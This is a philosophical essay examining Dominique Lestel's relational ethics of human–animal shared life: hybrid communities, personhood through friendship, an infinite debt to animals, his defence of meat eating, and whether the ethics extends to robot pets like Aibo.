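# Dominique Lestel's ethics of shared life with animals, and whether it extends to robots and AI

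## How Lestel describes communities of humans and animals, 1996 to 2012

Dominique Lestel is a French philosopher at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris who writes about how humans share their lives with other beings. He mainly argues that humans became human by living with animals and still need animals to be human. From this he concludes that humans owe animals a debt they can never repay. Since the 2000s he has also written about robot pets, humanoid robots and artificial intelligence as possible members of communities that include humans. This raises the question of whether an ethics that grew out of life with animals extends to machines.

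Lestel came to the subject partly through cognitive science. According to Creative Disturbance's biographical page, *Dominique Lestel*, he helped a physicist and a logician introduce its teaching at the ENS in the 1990s, before he moved to the philosophy department; he also ran a team on animal behaviour and cognition at the National Museum of Natural History until 2013. Some of his early work was an anthropology of laboratories, including those studying artificial intelligence, artificial life and ants. Estebanez (2013), in *Penser les communautés hybrides*, introduces him as a "field philosopher", one who goes to see the things he philosophises about. Lestel has led research on shared life with animals among the Teko people of the Amazon, and he has observed orangutans, as Taylor mentions in *L'animal est l'avenir de l'homme*, a review of Lestel's 2010 book of that name. In much of his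 writing, he argues with ethology, the science of animal behaviour.

### Moral standing and how philosophers usually settle it

A being has moral standing if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a parked car may wrong its owner, but it can't wrong the car. Most philosophers who write about animals decide who has standing by looking for a property. For Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian, the property is sentience, the capacity to suffer and to enjoy things. He argues that a being that can suffer has interests, and that equal interests deserve equal weight whatever the species. For Tom Regan, the American defender of animal rights, it is being "the subject of a life", which roughly means having beliefs, desires, memory, some sense of the future, and a life that can go better or worse for the one living it. Singer will trade one being's interests against another's and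 Regan will not, but both decide whether an individual has standing by checking whether it has the property. Nobody needs to have met the animal, which is a large part of the appeal, because a pig in a shed that no outsider will ever visit then has as good a claim as a family's dog.

Lestel argues against much of the field covered by Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer's *L’éthique animale* (Puf, 2015), the standard French survey of animal ethics.

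A relational ethics derives obligations from the relations beings have with each other. For example, a mother owes her own child things that she does not owe the child next door, and no property of either child explains the difference. Lestel's ethics is relational in this sense, but he also thinks that relations make the beings in them what they are.

### Relations before beings

Lestel explained his approach most plainly in an August 2012 interview with the geographer Jean Estebanez, who asked what people learn by taking an interest in animals. Lestel replied that one could say they learn about humans. If tool use is supposed to make humans special, for example, one checks whether animals use tools, what kind, and whether theirs differ from ours. He found this answer unsatisfying. He preferred to ask how two particular beings can live together, and how far each spills over into the other.

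So it is a question about links, Estebanez suggests. Lestel says no. To speak of a link is to picture beings who already exist and who then tie themselves to each other, and so make up a society. Lestel wants the opposite order, in which the relations define the beings. Estebanez comes back to the point later and asks whether an encounter and a shared life really differ in anything but length. Lestel half gives way. The difference is less radical than he had made it sound, he admits, but people who say "relation" usually have in mind two beings who were there first, whereas in a shared life the relation is there first and the beings develop out of it. (It does not help that he uses the same word for the brief encounter he is setting aside and for the thing he puts first.)

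Lestel illustrates this with an example from the ecophysiologist Scott Turner. Some small marine worms build channels in beach sand that filter water for their bodies. To a physiologist, anything that filters the body's water is a kidney, so it is hard to say where the worm stops and its environment begins. Lestel thinks that humans extend beyond their bodies in a similar way. He tells Estebanez that people become human in their relations with others who are not human. In *Shared life*, Lestel and Taylor (2013) write that humans form their picture of themselves with and through animals, and always through particular animals, which vary between cultures and between neighbours. They compare humans and animals to the fingers of a hand, and reject the comparison with immigrants whom a host must decide to welcome.

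The claim that relations come before the beings they connect is hard to accept literally. A kitten and a family both have to exist before they can meet, and a worm that builds its own kidney seems to exist before its relation. Most of what Lestel goes on to say needs only a more modest reading, that the abilities a being develops, its character and its place among others depend on the lives it has shared.

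Lestel bases the claim about humans on a generalisation from ethnography. In *Bêton*, an undated essay on city animals whose title combines the French words for "beast" and "concrete", he writes that there is apparently no human society without a privileged relation to at least one animal species. Even if this is true, something can be present in every society without having made people what they are. All known societies also use fire, for example. Lestel therefore still has to explain what living with animals did to humans, which he does mainly in his later writings on the debt.

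### The hybrid community

Lestel uses the term "hybrid community" for a group of humans and other beings who share meaning, interests and affects. He developed the idea in the second half of *L'Animalité* (1996), part of which appeared in English as "Hybrid Communities" (Lestel 2014). The first half of the book surveys how Western thinkers have pictured animals, from Descartes's animal-machines to feral children and talking apes. Lestel then proposes that animality develops between humans and animals, who share meaning and interests although they remain strange to one another.

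Lestel gives the most weight to meaning. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had argued that every species lives in its own world, made up of the things that have significance for it, and had described these worlds one species at a time. Lestel says that different species in a hybrid community build a common world, so one cannot understand the community by combining a zoologist's report on the animal with an anthropologist's report on the human. He wants a single method for both, which he calls etho-ethnology. He answers the objection that humans talk and animals do not by saying that fish swim and birds fly, yet nobody refuses to study them in the same way.

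The most fully developed example is the sociologist Jeffrey Bussolini's long study of four cats in a New York apartment, which Lestel, Bussolini and Chrulew (2014) draw on in *The Phenomenology of Animal Life*. One of the cats, Mimi, often led people to the bathroom, where she most liked to be petted. Once she broke off, ran a few steps into the hallway, stared at the observer and tilted her head three times towards the main room. When the observer got up to follow, she ran to a chair in full sunlight and was eager for more. Lestel and his co-authors favour a reading in which the bathroom has acquired a significance that belongs to this particular group of cats and people, rather than to a species as a whole.

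Lestel and colleagues defend anecdotes because controlled experiments will rarely show what a single unusual animal can do. The same cats support this point, since they learned to open the refrigerator and then to get past the tape and plastic child locks meant to stop them, which few researchers would have thought to test. That is evidence of ingenuity, but the case for shared meaning rests on exchanges like the one in the hallway, where much depends on the observer's interpretation. A sceptic will say that the people supplied most of the significance, and that a head tilt noted by someone fond of the cat is weak evidence.

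Interests and affects are easier to see. Lestel writes that each party has to get something out of the arrangement, and that much of the bond between people and their pets is mutual habituation, in which each is a drug for the other. Such communities take time to form and demand commitment, and their members rarely have the same status. Lestel also includes the animals that ethologists study, and says that equally strong bonds can arise between zoo animals and their keepers. He gives the example of a grandmother's dog, which he thinks is better understood as an extension of her than as something that belongs to her.

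### How an animal becomes a person

In *L'Animal singulier* (2004) Lestel turns from the group to its members. He recalls the three blows to human vanity that Freud listed: Copernicus took humans out of the centre of the universe, Darwin made them animals, and Freud denied them mastery of their own minds. Lestel adds a fourth blow, that humans are not the only subjects. He thinks ethology has shown that animals are subjects too, beings for whom what happens has meaning. In his account, certain animals in hybrid communities also become individuals, and some become persons.

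An individual, in this usage, has its own history in addition to those of its species and group. Wattana, an orangutan who grew up in the menagerie of the Jardin des Plantes in Paris, tied knots and worked at them with great concentration for up to an hour and a half. Primatologists had generally held that orangutans do not tie knots. Explaining Wattana's behavior requires knowing her biography, including the people and ropes in her life. Lestel therefore takes seriously the animal biographies and anecdotes that scientists tend to discard.

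For Lestel, a person is an individual who has become someone in particular for others, through close relationships and the stories people tell. He made explicit in *Les Amis de mes amis* (2007), a book on friendship across species, that being a person is a result of friendship and not a precondition for it, as Granjou (2014) summarizes his position in *The Friends of My Friends*. The human who lives with an animal passes personhood on to it. By friendship he means lasting attachment, with shared places and activities and some purpose beyond usefulness. Affection is only one form of it. Lestel thinks that how we live with an animal partly determines what sort of being it is, whereas Regan would have us find that out first and then work out how to treat it.

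Lestel seems to give shared life two roles. Sometimes it lets people notice a singular animal that was there all along, as Wattana's keepers could notice her knots. At other times it is what makes someone a person. A defender of Singer or Regan can accept the first role, since living with animals is a good way of learning about them. They disagree with Lestel about the second, which raises a serious difficulty, because if others make someone a person, others can also decline to. Lestel touches on this in a note to *L'Animal singulier*, where he observes that some people cannot be "co-personal" with certain humans whom they find too different, and suggests that one might rethink the whole question of racism from there. But anyone who thinks about racism will want to say that its victims were persons throughout, whatever the racist was able to share with them. It is not clear that one can say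 this if personhood comes from relationships, unless the victims' relationships with everybody else count, and then the theory has little to offer a being who has no relationships.

### The cat in the laboratory and the cat at home

Behaviourism treats an animal as a system of stimuli and reflexes and leaves out thought. Lestel says it weighed on the Western sciences of behaviour until at least the 1980s. Estebanez remarks in the interview that the scientists who run behaviourist studies in the laboratory often have a cat at home. Lestel agrees, and calls ethology and comparative psychology schizophrenic disciplines. He says nobody objects when researchers treat a cat as a mechanism in the laboratory and as a real member of the family at home. They get into trouble only if they try to see the cat in the laboratory the way they see it at home. He blames training and careers, and recalls that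 about ten years earlier an examining board told a student of his, who worked on orangutans, that it was not serious to speak of animal culture.

For Singer, if the two cats can suffer equally, their suffering counts equally. A scientist who accepts this at home but ignores it at work is therefore inconsistent.

Lestel plainly disapproves of the scientist too, but his own principles make it harder to explain why. If a cat becomes a person by living in a family, then the cat at home may be a person while a cat that has only ever known a cage is not, and the scientist has described both correctly. Lestel would surely reject that conclusion. One way to avoid it is to deny that the laboratory is a place without relations, as Lestel and colleagues do when they write that human presence never simply spoils an animal's nature, and that there are only various types of hybrid community. Keeping an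 animal in a cage is then also a relation, though a bad one. Taylor reports that in earlier books Lestel had described how an animal that people mistreat may turn itself into an automaton to cope, and on this account the experimenter has helped to produce the mechanism he thinks he has discovered.

I find this the best reply open to Lestel, but it has a price.

Calling the automaton a damaged cat requires some idea of what the cat could have been in better company, which is a fact about the cat. The judgment therefore depends on a property of the cat after all, even if it is only the capacity to flourish in a shared life.

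### What follows about obligation

Up to this point Lestel has mostly described who lives with whom, and that alone is not enough to work out what anyone should do. Hybrid communities include happy households and, if the reply about the cage is right, bad laboratories as well, so he also needs a way to tell the good ones from the bad.

In his interview with Estebanez, Lestel comes closest to a moral claim when he discusses humanism. He says that humanists put forward the equality of all humans, but that this also means whatever is not human has no importance. He calls this view no longer tenable, and Singer would agree with him on that point. In the essay on cities, Lestel writes that animals remind us of a community of the living to which we belong by full right and by full duty, but he does not list the duties. He thinks it difficult to make an animal a citizen like other citizens, and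 wants cities to invent a place for it, such as play areas for humans and animals together.

One can extend Lestel's account to say that if the dog is part of the grandmother, whoever takes it away injures her more deeply than a thief who takes her television. Others therefore have an obligation not to take the dog, which Singer's theory accounts for only indirectly, by counting her distress. But that obligation is to the grandmother. For the dog to have moral standing, its treatment must matter for its own sake, and to establish that, Lestel needs to appeal to the dog's own attachments and its stake in how things go. He could do so, since he holds that animals are subjects and, as Taylor notes, that they feel pain and pleasure, but he does not make either fact the foundation of his ethics.

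Lestel's ethics is harder to apply to animals that people have no relationship with. His catalogue of city animals includes the ones people eat, which stay out of sight until they are dead. Hardly any city dweller shares meaning or affection with them. An ethics based on actual companionship would seem to give cats a great deal of consideration and pigs very little, which is roughly how most people already behave. Lestel later responds with the idea of an infinite debt, which humans owe to animals well beyond their own households, and he combines it with a defence of eating meat.

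He also leaves open who can enter a relation. When Estebanez asks about agency, Lestel proposes asking what the other can do and what one can do to it, rather than what it is. His example is ghosts, which affect the physical world because people act on account of them, and which shamans and sorcerers can act on. By that test, many things can take part in human life, including robot pets. The test does not show that anyone can wrong a ghost. In the same interview, Lestel says that the question of how beings enter into relation still needs more work.

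## The debt to animals and the defence of eating them, 2009 to 2014

In July 2009, at the "Minding Animals" conference in Newcastle, Australia, Lestel presented the idea that every human owes a debt to animals, whether or not they live with one. Such a debt would extend further than an ethics based on companionship, which has little to offer a pig that nobody has met. He developed the talk into an essay, "The Infinite Debt of the Human Towards the Animal", which the journal *Angelaki* published in 2014. His book *L'Animal est l'avenir de l'homme* ("The animal is the future of man", 2010) has a chapter on the debt, and in *Apologie du carnivore* (2011) he argues that people who take the debt seriously should eat meat.

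### Derrida's cat and Shepard's hunters

The essay brings together two thinkers who had little contact. One is Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher of deconstruction, who described his embarrassment at standing naked while his cat looked at him. He used the scene to criticise a long line of philosophers who had looked at animals without considering that the animals looked back. Derrida thought that people can neither draw a firm line between humans and animals nor do without one. Lestel takes from him the idea that a human and an animal meet by seeing and being seen, often somewhere as private as a bathroom. But he complains that Derrida never tried to find out what ethologists and comparative psychologists had learned about animals over the previous thirty years.

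Lestel draws on the American essayist Paul Shepard (1925–1996) for an account of how animals shaped humans. Shepard argued that human intelligence developed through dealings with animals, so people need them for the growth of their minds as well as for food. In his account, people take in animals first as a substance, then in thought, and finally as part of their psychological make-up. Lestel thinks the need continues today. In a note to the essay, he recalls a doctor in a Samuel Butler novel who prescribes "a course of the larger mammals" to a depressed patient.

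The 2010 book makes the same claim at more length. Hollis Taylor reports that Lestel reviews the economic, ecological, spiritual and intellectual benefits animals have brought, and concludes that the human spirit needs the animal to become and remain human. In another paper, which Science 2.0 covered in *Embrace your animality says French philosopher*, he treats becoming human as something people keep doing, whereas others see it as a threshold their ancestors crossed long ago. He therefore thinks that when a species dies out, both human culture and the ecosystem lose something.

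### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humans became human through their dealings with animals, which they hunted, ate, watched and thought about.
2. Humans still need animals in order to remain human.
3. This dependence is a good thing. It gives people minds and characters that they would not otherwise have.
4. Animals can look back at the humans who depend on them, so they are more than a resource like water.
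5. Whoever receives something from other living beings owes them something in return.
6. Humans have nothing to give that would match what made them human.
7. Humans therefore owe animals a debt that they can never repay, and their responsibility lies in trying to repay it anyway.

The argument needs something like the claim that animals look back, since people also depend on the sun and owe it nothing. Derrida is a second source for the claim that no return could be enough. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss had described gifts as obliging the receiver to give something back. Derrida replied that a true gift is one that nobody can repay, and Lestel adopts this view in *Apologie du carnivore*.

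The step from receiving something to owing something is the hardest to defend. People usually owe gratitude to those who meant to help them, and animals did not mean to help humans develop minds. One could instead base the debt on what humans took, since someone who has grown rich on another person's unpaid work owes that person a great deal, even if the work was never a gift. This seems to me a more plausible basis for a debt to animals, but it fits less well with Lestel's defence of eating them, because we would expect such a debtor to stop taking first.

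Calling the debt infinite also gives surprisingly little guidance. If someone owes a thousand euros, paying back a hundred helps. If the debt is infinite, every payment leaves as much outstanding as before, so the size of the debt cannot tell anyone whether to found a sanctuary or light a candle. Lestel has to get his practical advice from somewhere else. He finds it in an ethics of reciprocity, on which living beings must take part in exchange with one another, and in a duty to commemorate the debt constantly. (He credits the philosopher Vinciane Despret with the idea of commemoration, which came up over two bottles of wine.)

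### Why Lestel thinks people should eat meat

*Apologie du carnivore* appeared in English as *Eat This Book* (2016), with its chapters arranged as a menu. In it, Lestel argues against the "ethical vegetarian", his term for anyone, including vegans, who considers eating meat evil and wants everyone to stop. He is not concerned with people who avoid meat for their health or because they dislike it. In the main chapter, *The Ethics of the Carnivore* (2016), he concedes that humans can eat meat but do not have to, that vegetable protein would do perfectly well, and that most meat eaters defend themselves badly.

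Lestel's model is the Algonquin of Canada, as the anthropologist Marie-Pierre Bousquet describes them. They consider it acceptable to kill an animal for food if the hunter causes as little suffering as possible and uses every usable part of the body. Killing for entertainment, or just to get rid of an animal, is wrong in their view. Hunters thank the animal's spirit for its gift and must behave so that the species continues to flourish.

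Lestel takes from this the idea that whoever eats an animal becomes dependent on the animals that remain and on whoever is responsible for them, including the spirit. He does not necessarily believe in spirits, but he is interested in their function, which is to make people negotiate with something they do not control. He even calls meat an addiction, though a constructive one.

He contrasts this "ethic of shared life" with an ethic of compassion, in which we care about others because they suffer, and an ethic of equality, in which we care about them because they are as intelligent as we are. In an ethic of shared life, Lestel writes, I care for the other because each of us is a condition of the other's existence. Suffering becomes secondary, although he adds that making an animal suffer is never legitimate.

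Someone who accepts all this may still wonder why we have to eat meat, rather than simply acknowledge that humans are animals and depend on other animals. Lestel answers that the connection has to be bodily, and that merely acknowledging it would be like talking about sex instead of having it. To those who would rather pet animals than eat them, he says that petting works well enough with companion animals but is hard to extend to the rest. In any case, he is asking what it means for humans to have to share their lives with other animals, not how to get along with a particular cat.

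This still doesn't show that the connection requires meat. The body of someone who lives on beans and fruit depends every day on the bees that pollinate the crops and the worms that turn over the soil. Some communities in India have eaten no meat for generations, and it would be strange to say that their members are less fully human or know less about animality.

Lestel provides another way of taking part. He thinks the real scandal is that humans eat too many animals and refuse to be eaten by them. He suggests leaving one's corpse to animals, as he says the Sioux do, and describes cremation as the theft of a cadaver. By that standard, a vegan who leaves her body to vultures does more for reciprocity than a meat eater who is cremated. A review article on animal studies that Barnes & Noble reprints on its page for the book identifies the same passage as the most promising one, and raises the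 question of what the debate would look like if it began from the fact that humans are edible too.

### The charge that vegans put humans above nature

Lestel mainly accuses vegans of bringing back the human exceptionalism they want to abolish. In *The Posture of the Human Exception*, an extract from the French book, he argues that the traditional humanist and the vegan both set humans apart from animals. The humanist concludes that using animals as instruments is not necessarily wrong. The vegan concludes the opposite, but treats humans as the only potentially carnivorous animal that must rise above predation. Lestel calls this a posture of apartheid, in which even a harmless animal has to stay at a distance.

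He is thinking of distance in a very physical sense. When a person eats meat, the animal's flesh becomes human flesh, and Lestel calls this being "intoxicated" by the animal. He takes up Florence Burgat's discussion of transplants from animals to humans, in which a specialist says that he owes it to his patients to reassure them that they still belong to the human race. For Lestel the vegan shares the fear behind that reassurance and refuses to let another species transform her body. (Burgat herself did not end up defending meat. In her later book *L'humanité carnivore*, which Salaris (2018) reviewed in *Humanity and Butchery*, she treats meat eating as an institution that needs explaining.)

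The accusation holds only if vegetarians have left what Lestel calls the circle of life, and his own definition of predation makes this doubtful. In *The Ethics of the Carnivore* he says that all animals are predators, even cows, because cows feed on grass. He also mentions acacias that make their leaves toxic when antelopes attack them. By that definition, a person who eats lentils is a predator too. Lestel anticipates this objection and answers that vegetarians never justify their diet by a wish to get closer to plants. He may be right about what vegetarians say, but whatever their reasons for eating lentils, they are still eating another living being.

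Lestel also appeals to predation among animals, asking what sort of pride could lead us to call it unethical for one living being to do what others do. The philosopher Enrique Utria offers an answer in *La « viande heureuse »* ("Happy meat"), an attack on several French defenders of traditional farming. He is responding to Francis Wolff, who had argued that animals cannot have rights because granting the wolf a right to live would take that right away from the lamb. Utria replies that the lamb has no right against the wolf, because the wolf cannot act morally, just as nobody has a right against an avalanche. The lamb can still have a right against humans, who can decide whether to kill it.

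This answers Lestel too. A vegan can say that humans have duties that wolves lack without saying that humans are worth more than wolves, just as adults have duties that toddlers lack. And if the fact that other animals do something were enough to excuse it, that would excuse much more than eating meat, including killing a rival's young, as male lions often do. Lestel considers a related objection, that his argument resembles social Darwinism, and replies that the social Darwinists wanted to regulate social behaviour while he is talking about fundamental metabolic processes. That reply rules out the lion example, since killing cubs is not a metabolic process. However, humans need food to sustain their metabolism, and Lestel has already agreed that the food need not be meat.

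Lestel's own ethical carnivore is hardly an ordinary animal either, since no wolf holds a ceremony for the deer it eats or worries about owing it a debt. In a later essay, *The Animal as the Future of the Human* (2022), Lestel says openly that humans have a special status, because they can relate to other animals in ways that no other animal can. This exceptionalism is friendlier than the humanist's, but it is hard to see why vegans couldn't claim it too, by saying that sparing other animals is one of those ways.

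### How he condemns industrial farming

Lestel calls factory farming a disgrace. This is consistent with his principles, because an ethics of reciprocity limits what one may take. The hunter must take no more than is necessary and must not endanger the system on which everyone depends. Lestel therefore accuses the vegetarian of the sin of pride, for trying to leave the exchange between living beings, and the "hypercarnivore" of rich countries of the sin of greed, for eating far more meat than any real dependence requires without thinking about where it came from.

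Lestel takes the people he calls "political" vegetarians more seriously than his other opponents. They object that it is deadly and insane for billions of people to eat meat regularly. They argue that only factory farms can produce meat for the present population, so ending factory farming means giving up meat. Lestel accepts much of this but thinks one can campaign for a drastic reduction without a ban. He proposes eating meat rarely, making each meal of it a ceremony, and using only animals that people have treated well. He quotes the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who predicted in 1996 that meat would become a rare and expensive dish that people approached with some anxiety, like blowfish in Japan.

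His position is therefore consistent, but it condemns most of the meat that people in rich countries buy. In an ordinary supermarket, Lestel's ethical carnivore and a vegetarian would buy much the same things. They would disagree about a few solemn meat dinners a year and about what it means to refuse them. A notice of *Apologie du carnivore* in *Sciences Humaines* questions his claim that cruelty is a law of life, on the grounds that carnivores hardly think of themselves as cruel when they slice a sausage. This seems true of most people who eat sausages, but Lestel considers that lack of awareness part of what is wrong with them.

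### How far to take the book seriously

Reviewers of *Eat This Book* have mostly been unpersuaded. Angus Taylor (2020) finds no logically sound case against ethical vegetarianism in the book, though he expects the "circle of life" to keep its appeal. The article that Barnes & Noble reprints calls Lestel's ethical vegetarian a straw man, because he attributes the position to no major thinker and assembles it from scattered remarks. It also calls his use of indigenous traditions superficial.

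Its author then tries a more generous reading, that Lestel may not believe what he is defending and may want to unsettle readers who are too sure of themselves. The book opens with a line from Kierkegaard about irony, and its postface suggests "nonreligious federal theocracies", probably as a joke, as part of a political solution to factory farming. But it is safer to assume that Lestel means the central claim. He had already defended meat eating in the 2010 book, where, as Taylor notes, he lists "people who love animals should refuse to eat meat" among the stock arguments of those who oppose animal rights. In 2014 he published an extract in *Angelaki* with an abstract in which he flatly calls veganism "inconsistent, speciesist and unrealistic", and his 2022 essay still counts metabolism among the ways in which humans relate to other animals.

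### What the debt does for the animal on the plate

Lestel's principles now give the pig in the shed some protection. They forbid making it suffer, killing it for fun or wasting its meat. The ban on making it suffer can naturally be read as a duty to the pig, which would give the pig some moral standing. But under these principles it has no claim to go on living. Tom Regan holds that killing a healthy pig for food wrongs it, however kindly the farmer has treated it. Peter Singer is less absolute about killing, but he would at least weigh the pig's loss against the diner's gain, and by Lestel's own account the diner does not need the protein.

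This fits awkwardly with Lestel's earlier work, in which an animal that shares people's lives can become a person through friendship. Lestel writes that one can pet an animal and eat it too, and in the same passage he distinguishes the philosophy of identity he is offering from a philosophy of neighbourly relations. But a family that raises a pig as a friend has to deal with both at once. Friendship gives them reasons that concern this pig in particular, while the debt concerns animals in general. Lestel does not say which should prevail when the family decides whether to eat the pig, though most people who have had an animal as a friend would readily put the friendship first.

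Owing a debt to animals is in any case an odd reason for killing them. Someone who owes his life to the people of a village cannot honour the debt by eating one of them, however reverently he does it. Lestel's best answer is that the hunter owes the debt to the animals he has not eaten, since he depends on them, and can be said to honour it by helping them to thrive. This removes the paradox, but the debt then does nothing to protect the animal about to be killed, which needs protection most. On these terms, a farmer could honour the debt perfectly while killing every pig he raises, as long as he replaced them.

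Utria notes Lestel's point that many animals would never have been born if everyone became vegan, but replies that there would still be some. Goats live wild in Australia, and experiments suggest that even domestic hens can survive and breed in the wild under some conditions. More importantly, Utria argues, giving someone a life does not include permission to end it. Parents give their children life, often a good one, but may not kill them when they stop being profitable.

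Lestel also speaks of the animal's "gift of itself", which would make the killing look less like theft. Utria mainly criticises a similar idea in the work of Jocelyne Porcher, a sociologist of livestock farming who describes farmers and their animals as exchanging gifts. By Utria's account, this exchange ends with the animals dead and the humans in infinite debt. Lestel uses the same phrase, but his theory is about what made humans human, not about farmers and their herds. Utria objects that animals run away from danger and resist death, so humans take their lives rather than receive them as a gift.

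Lestel can avoid this as long as the spirit gives the deer, since the Algonquin hunter thanks the spirit and doesn't need the deer's consent. But Lestel tells readers who don't believe in spirits to attend to the spirits' function instead. That function can remind people that they depend on something outside themselves, though it can't replace the spirit as the giver of the deer.

An ethics based on relations does not have to end in vegetarianism. In the French antispeciesist journal *Les Cahiers antispécistes* (2019), Agnese Pignataro describes a dispute among people who base ethics on care. Some think that caring for animals rules out killing them, while others see real care in traditional farming. The same disagreement is possible over Lestel's idea of a debt to animals. Someone could accept all seven steps of his argument and still decide that, because the debt is so large, they should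 at least not add to it by eating animals.

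## Robot pets and the question of what counts as living, 2004 to 2017

Lestel was already thinking about robots while he worked out his account of life with animals. *L'Animal singulier* (2004) discusses animalised artefacts, made things such as Sony's robot dog Aibo that people live with somewhat as they live with an animal. In his essay on city animals, Lestel predicts a boom in "animaubots", robot animals that their owners can switch off and leave in a cupboard during the holidays. He had seen people grow attached to the Tamagotchi, a Japanese toy that had to be fed and washed and "died" if neglected, and do their best to look after it. But he warns in a note that an animal without needs is no longer an animal, since having to take a dog out is part of what makes it a real dog.

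According to Granjou, Lestel argues in *Les Amis de mes amis* (2007) that people can be friends with artefacts as they can with animals, and that such friendships can enrich their lives. Friendship in his sense does not require the machine to feel anything, because it is an attachment that even a Tamagotchi can inspire. Still, if friendship can turn an animal into a person, a well-loved Tamagotchi ought at least to be a candidate for personhood.

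Four years later, Lestel (2011) was much less cheerful. In *Emerging Hybrids, Biodiversity & Human Future*, he describes Western technology as a long attempt to free humans from nature, and warns of an "insidious spell" that leads people to sincerely prefer artefacts to animals. His main evidence comes from Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT who studies how people relate to computers. By his account, teenagers she met at a zoo in Orlando found artificial turtles more alive than real ones. Lestel suggests that nothing was wrong with the teenagers' minds, an idea he calls terrifying, and that they may have been adapting to a world in which natural animals have almost disappeared.

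Some remarks at a zoo are weak evidence for that conclusion, since the real turtles may not have moved much. But the worry follows from Lestel's argument about the debt. If humans need animals to remain human, a robot that satisfies the wish for an animal does harm even if it deceives nobody. In the 2012 interview with Estebanez, Lestel says that artefacts are replacing animals in Japan and expects companion machines to outnumber animals there within a few years. He also calls the new arrangements with machines extremely interesting, and wonders whether technology could lead people back to animals.

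### Lestel's answers to Sparrow and Turkle

Lestel spent 2013 and 2014 on research leave at the University of Tokyo, and he wrote more favorably about machines in the essays that came out of it. In *The Animality to Come*, published in the journal Ctrl-Z in 2016, he discusses robot pets alongside a virtual sheepdog and a rabbit that carried a jellyfish gene and glowed green under the right light. He would rather ask how such creatures affect our idea of an animal than accept them as animals like any others or dismiss them as mere machines, both of which he thinks are sterile.

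The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow had made a moral case against robot dogs. As Lestel presents it, Sparrow objects that Aibo looks like a living creature without being one, so people may take too seriously something that is not a real relationship, and that giving such robots to old people would encourage them to see an inner life in lifeless equipment. Lestel replies that this moralises the question to avoid answering it. He argues that nobody can say Aibo's owners are confused before working out what Aibo is, and he doubts that the categories "animal" and "machine" can still settle that.

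He asks us to imagine a film in which sadists mutilate purely digital dogs, and says people would rightly find it disgusting even though nobody suffers. He is right, but the film shows dogs, and enjoying it would reflect badly on the viewer. That is enough to explain the disgust without supposing that the digital dogs were wronged.

Lestel also disputes Robert Nozick's argument that most people would refuse to plug into a machine that gave them a pleasant illusion of living, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. Lestel answers that what counts as real is negotiable. That is partly true, since a family can decide whether Aibo has a name and a place by the sofa, but they can't decide whether it misses its owner when he goes into hospital. Sparrow's worry is partly about facts of this second kind, so Lestel's reply doesn't remove it. A daughter who visits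 her father less often because he has a robot dog for company may be relying on an attachment the robot doesn't have.

He is ruder about Turkle, calling her obsessed with "essentialist fears of another era". He returns to the turtles, but this time he says it is better to understand how the children sort the world than to worry about it. He does not mention that he had worried about it himself. Turkle had also observed children who would not accept that their Aibo was interchangeable with any other. Lestel sensibly declines to conclude that the robot has the same status for them as a dog. He thinks it is something other than a simple machine and probably other than a dog, and he cites research by the ethologist Enikő Kubinyi and colleagues in which even real dogs treated Aibo as something in between.

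None of this addresses the worry from 2011, because someone can agree that Aibo is a new kind of thing and still regret that children prefer it to dogs.

### Acting ethically before knowing what something is

The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas based ethics on responsibility for the other person. Lestel, following John Llewelyn's reading, says that for Levinas I can be responsible only towards creatures who can have responsibilities themselves and with whom I can have a discussion. This would exclude dogs as well as robot dogs, and seemingly newborn babies too. Lestel's main objection is that Levinas fixes in advance who qualifies, even though creatures of uncertain status keep appearing.

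Lestel separates two meanings of ethics. "Ethics 1" concerns how people should act with others. "Ethics 2" is a practice through which they come to regard something as an other at all. He suggests that we might come to see animalised artefacts as others by acting ethically with them.

This reverses the usual order. Singer would first find out whether Aibo can suffer before working out how people should treat it. In ethics 2, the owner starts by treating Aibo considerately, perhaps by not kicking it and by speaking to it when she comes home. This habit changes how she perceives Aibo, and eventually she meets it as an other. Aibo gains moral standing only at the end of this process, if at all.

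This is plausible as psychology. Parents talk to babies long before the babies can answer, and this is part of how the babies learn to converse. Conversely, someone who spends years handling pigs as units of production probably finds it easier not to see a pig as someone.

If Aibo acquires moral standing only at the end of the process, that standing can't be the reason to start treating it well. Lestel hints at another reason when he asks whether the ethical relation, through which we construct our own identity, might matter more than the nature of the other being. But that reason concerns us rather than Aibo. It resembles Kant's view that people should not be cruel to dogs because cruelty makes them harder towards humans, not because it wrongs the dog.

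It must also be possible for the practice to fail. Someone who spoke politely to a kettle for years might come to feel that it was an other, but only the speaker would have changed, whereas a baby has capacities that conversation can develop. Lestel would point out that Aibo differs from a kettle because the history it shares with its owner shapes how it behaves. That makes Aibo a better candidate for being an other, but leaves open whether it minds how its owner treats it.

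### What James and Turing have to do with being alive

In *How Machines Force Us to Rethink What It Means to Be Living*, Lestel (2017) tries to describe what happens when someone recognises a machine as living. He starts from two older texts, neither about life.

In a note of 1908, the American philosopher William James considered whether a man could fall in love with a machine exactly like a woman. James thought not, because she could not really care about him and her behaviour would be outward signs with no consciousness behind them. Lestel says the decisive point is that the machine gives the man no opportunity to believe that she cares. On this view, being in love depends on how a person imagines the other sees them.

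In 2011 Lestel had taken James to mean that a man could love only a woman who really admired him. That reading fits the argument about consciousness better, but it is awkward for Lestel's later view, because someone who wants admiration wants the other person to really admire him. If he found out that he had been fooled, it would be little consolation that he had had an excellent opportunity to believe it.

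The other text is Alan Turing's 1950 article on the imitation game. A questioner exchanges messages with a human and a computer in separate rooms, and the computer passes if the questioner takes it for the human. Lestel likes that Turing doesn't define intelligence. Turing sets up a procedure for admitting candidates to a club, and people can improve a procedure, whereas James's "belief" is hard to specify.

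Lestel extends the procedure from intelligence to life. He replaces the question "What is a living being?" with "What is a living being for me?", and answers that you are living for me if I can experience you as living when we meet. I must be able to attribute to you a will, a desire or simply a point of view that encounters mine, and this works better if your point of view is focused on me. This is the second-person view of the living. Martin Buber had described how an individual emerges in the relation between I and Thou, but he mostly limited his account to humans and God. Lestel extends the relation to animals and machines, and gives biologists only an advisory role in deciding what is alive.

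Lestel gives the name "existential robotics" to the design of robots meant to share people's lives rather than perform tasks. He thinks these robots have more in common with puppets and amulets than engineers like to admit. When he said so at a conference on artificial life in 1993, the engineers rejected the idea. A puppet comes alive only if the puppeteer and the audience work together to make it so. People who want a living robot likewise have to make room for it and change their own lives to suit it, because wanting it is necessary but not enough. For Lestel, being alive is something that people and things keep up together, so no one could detect it by inspecting the robot alone.

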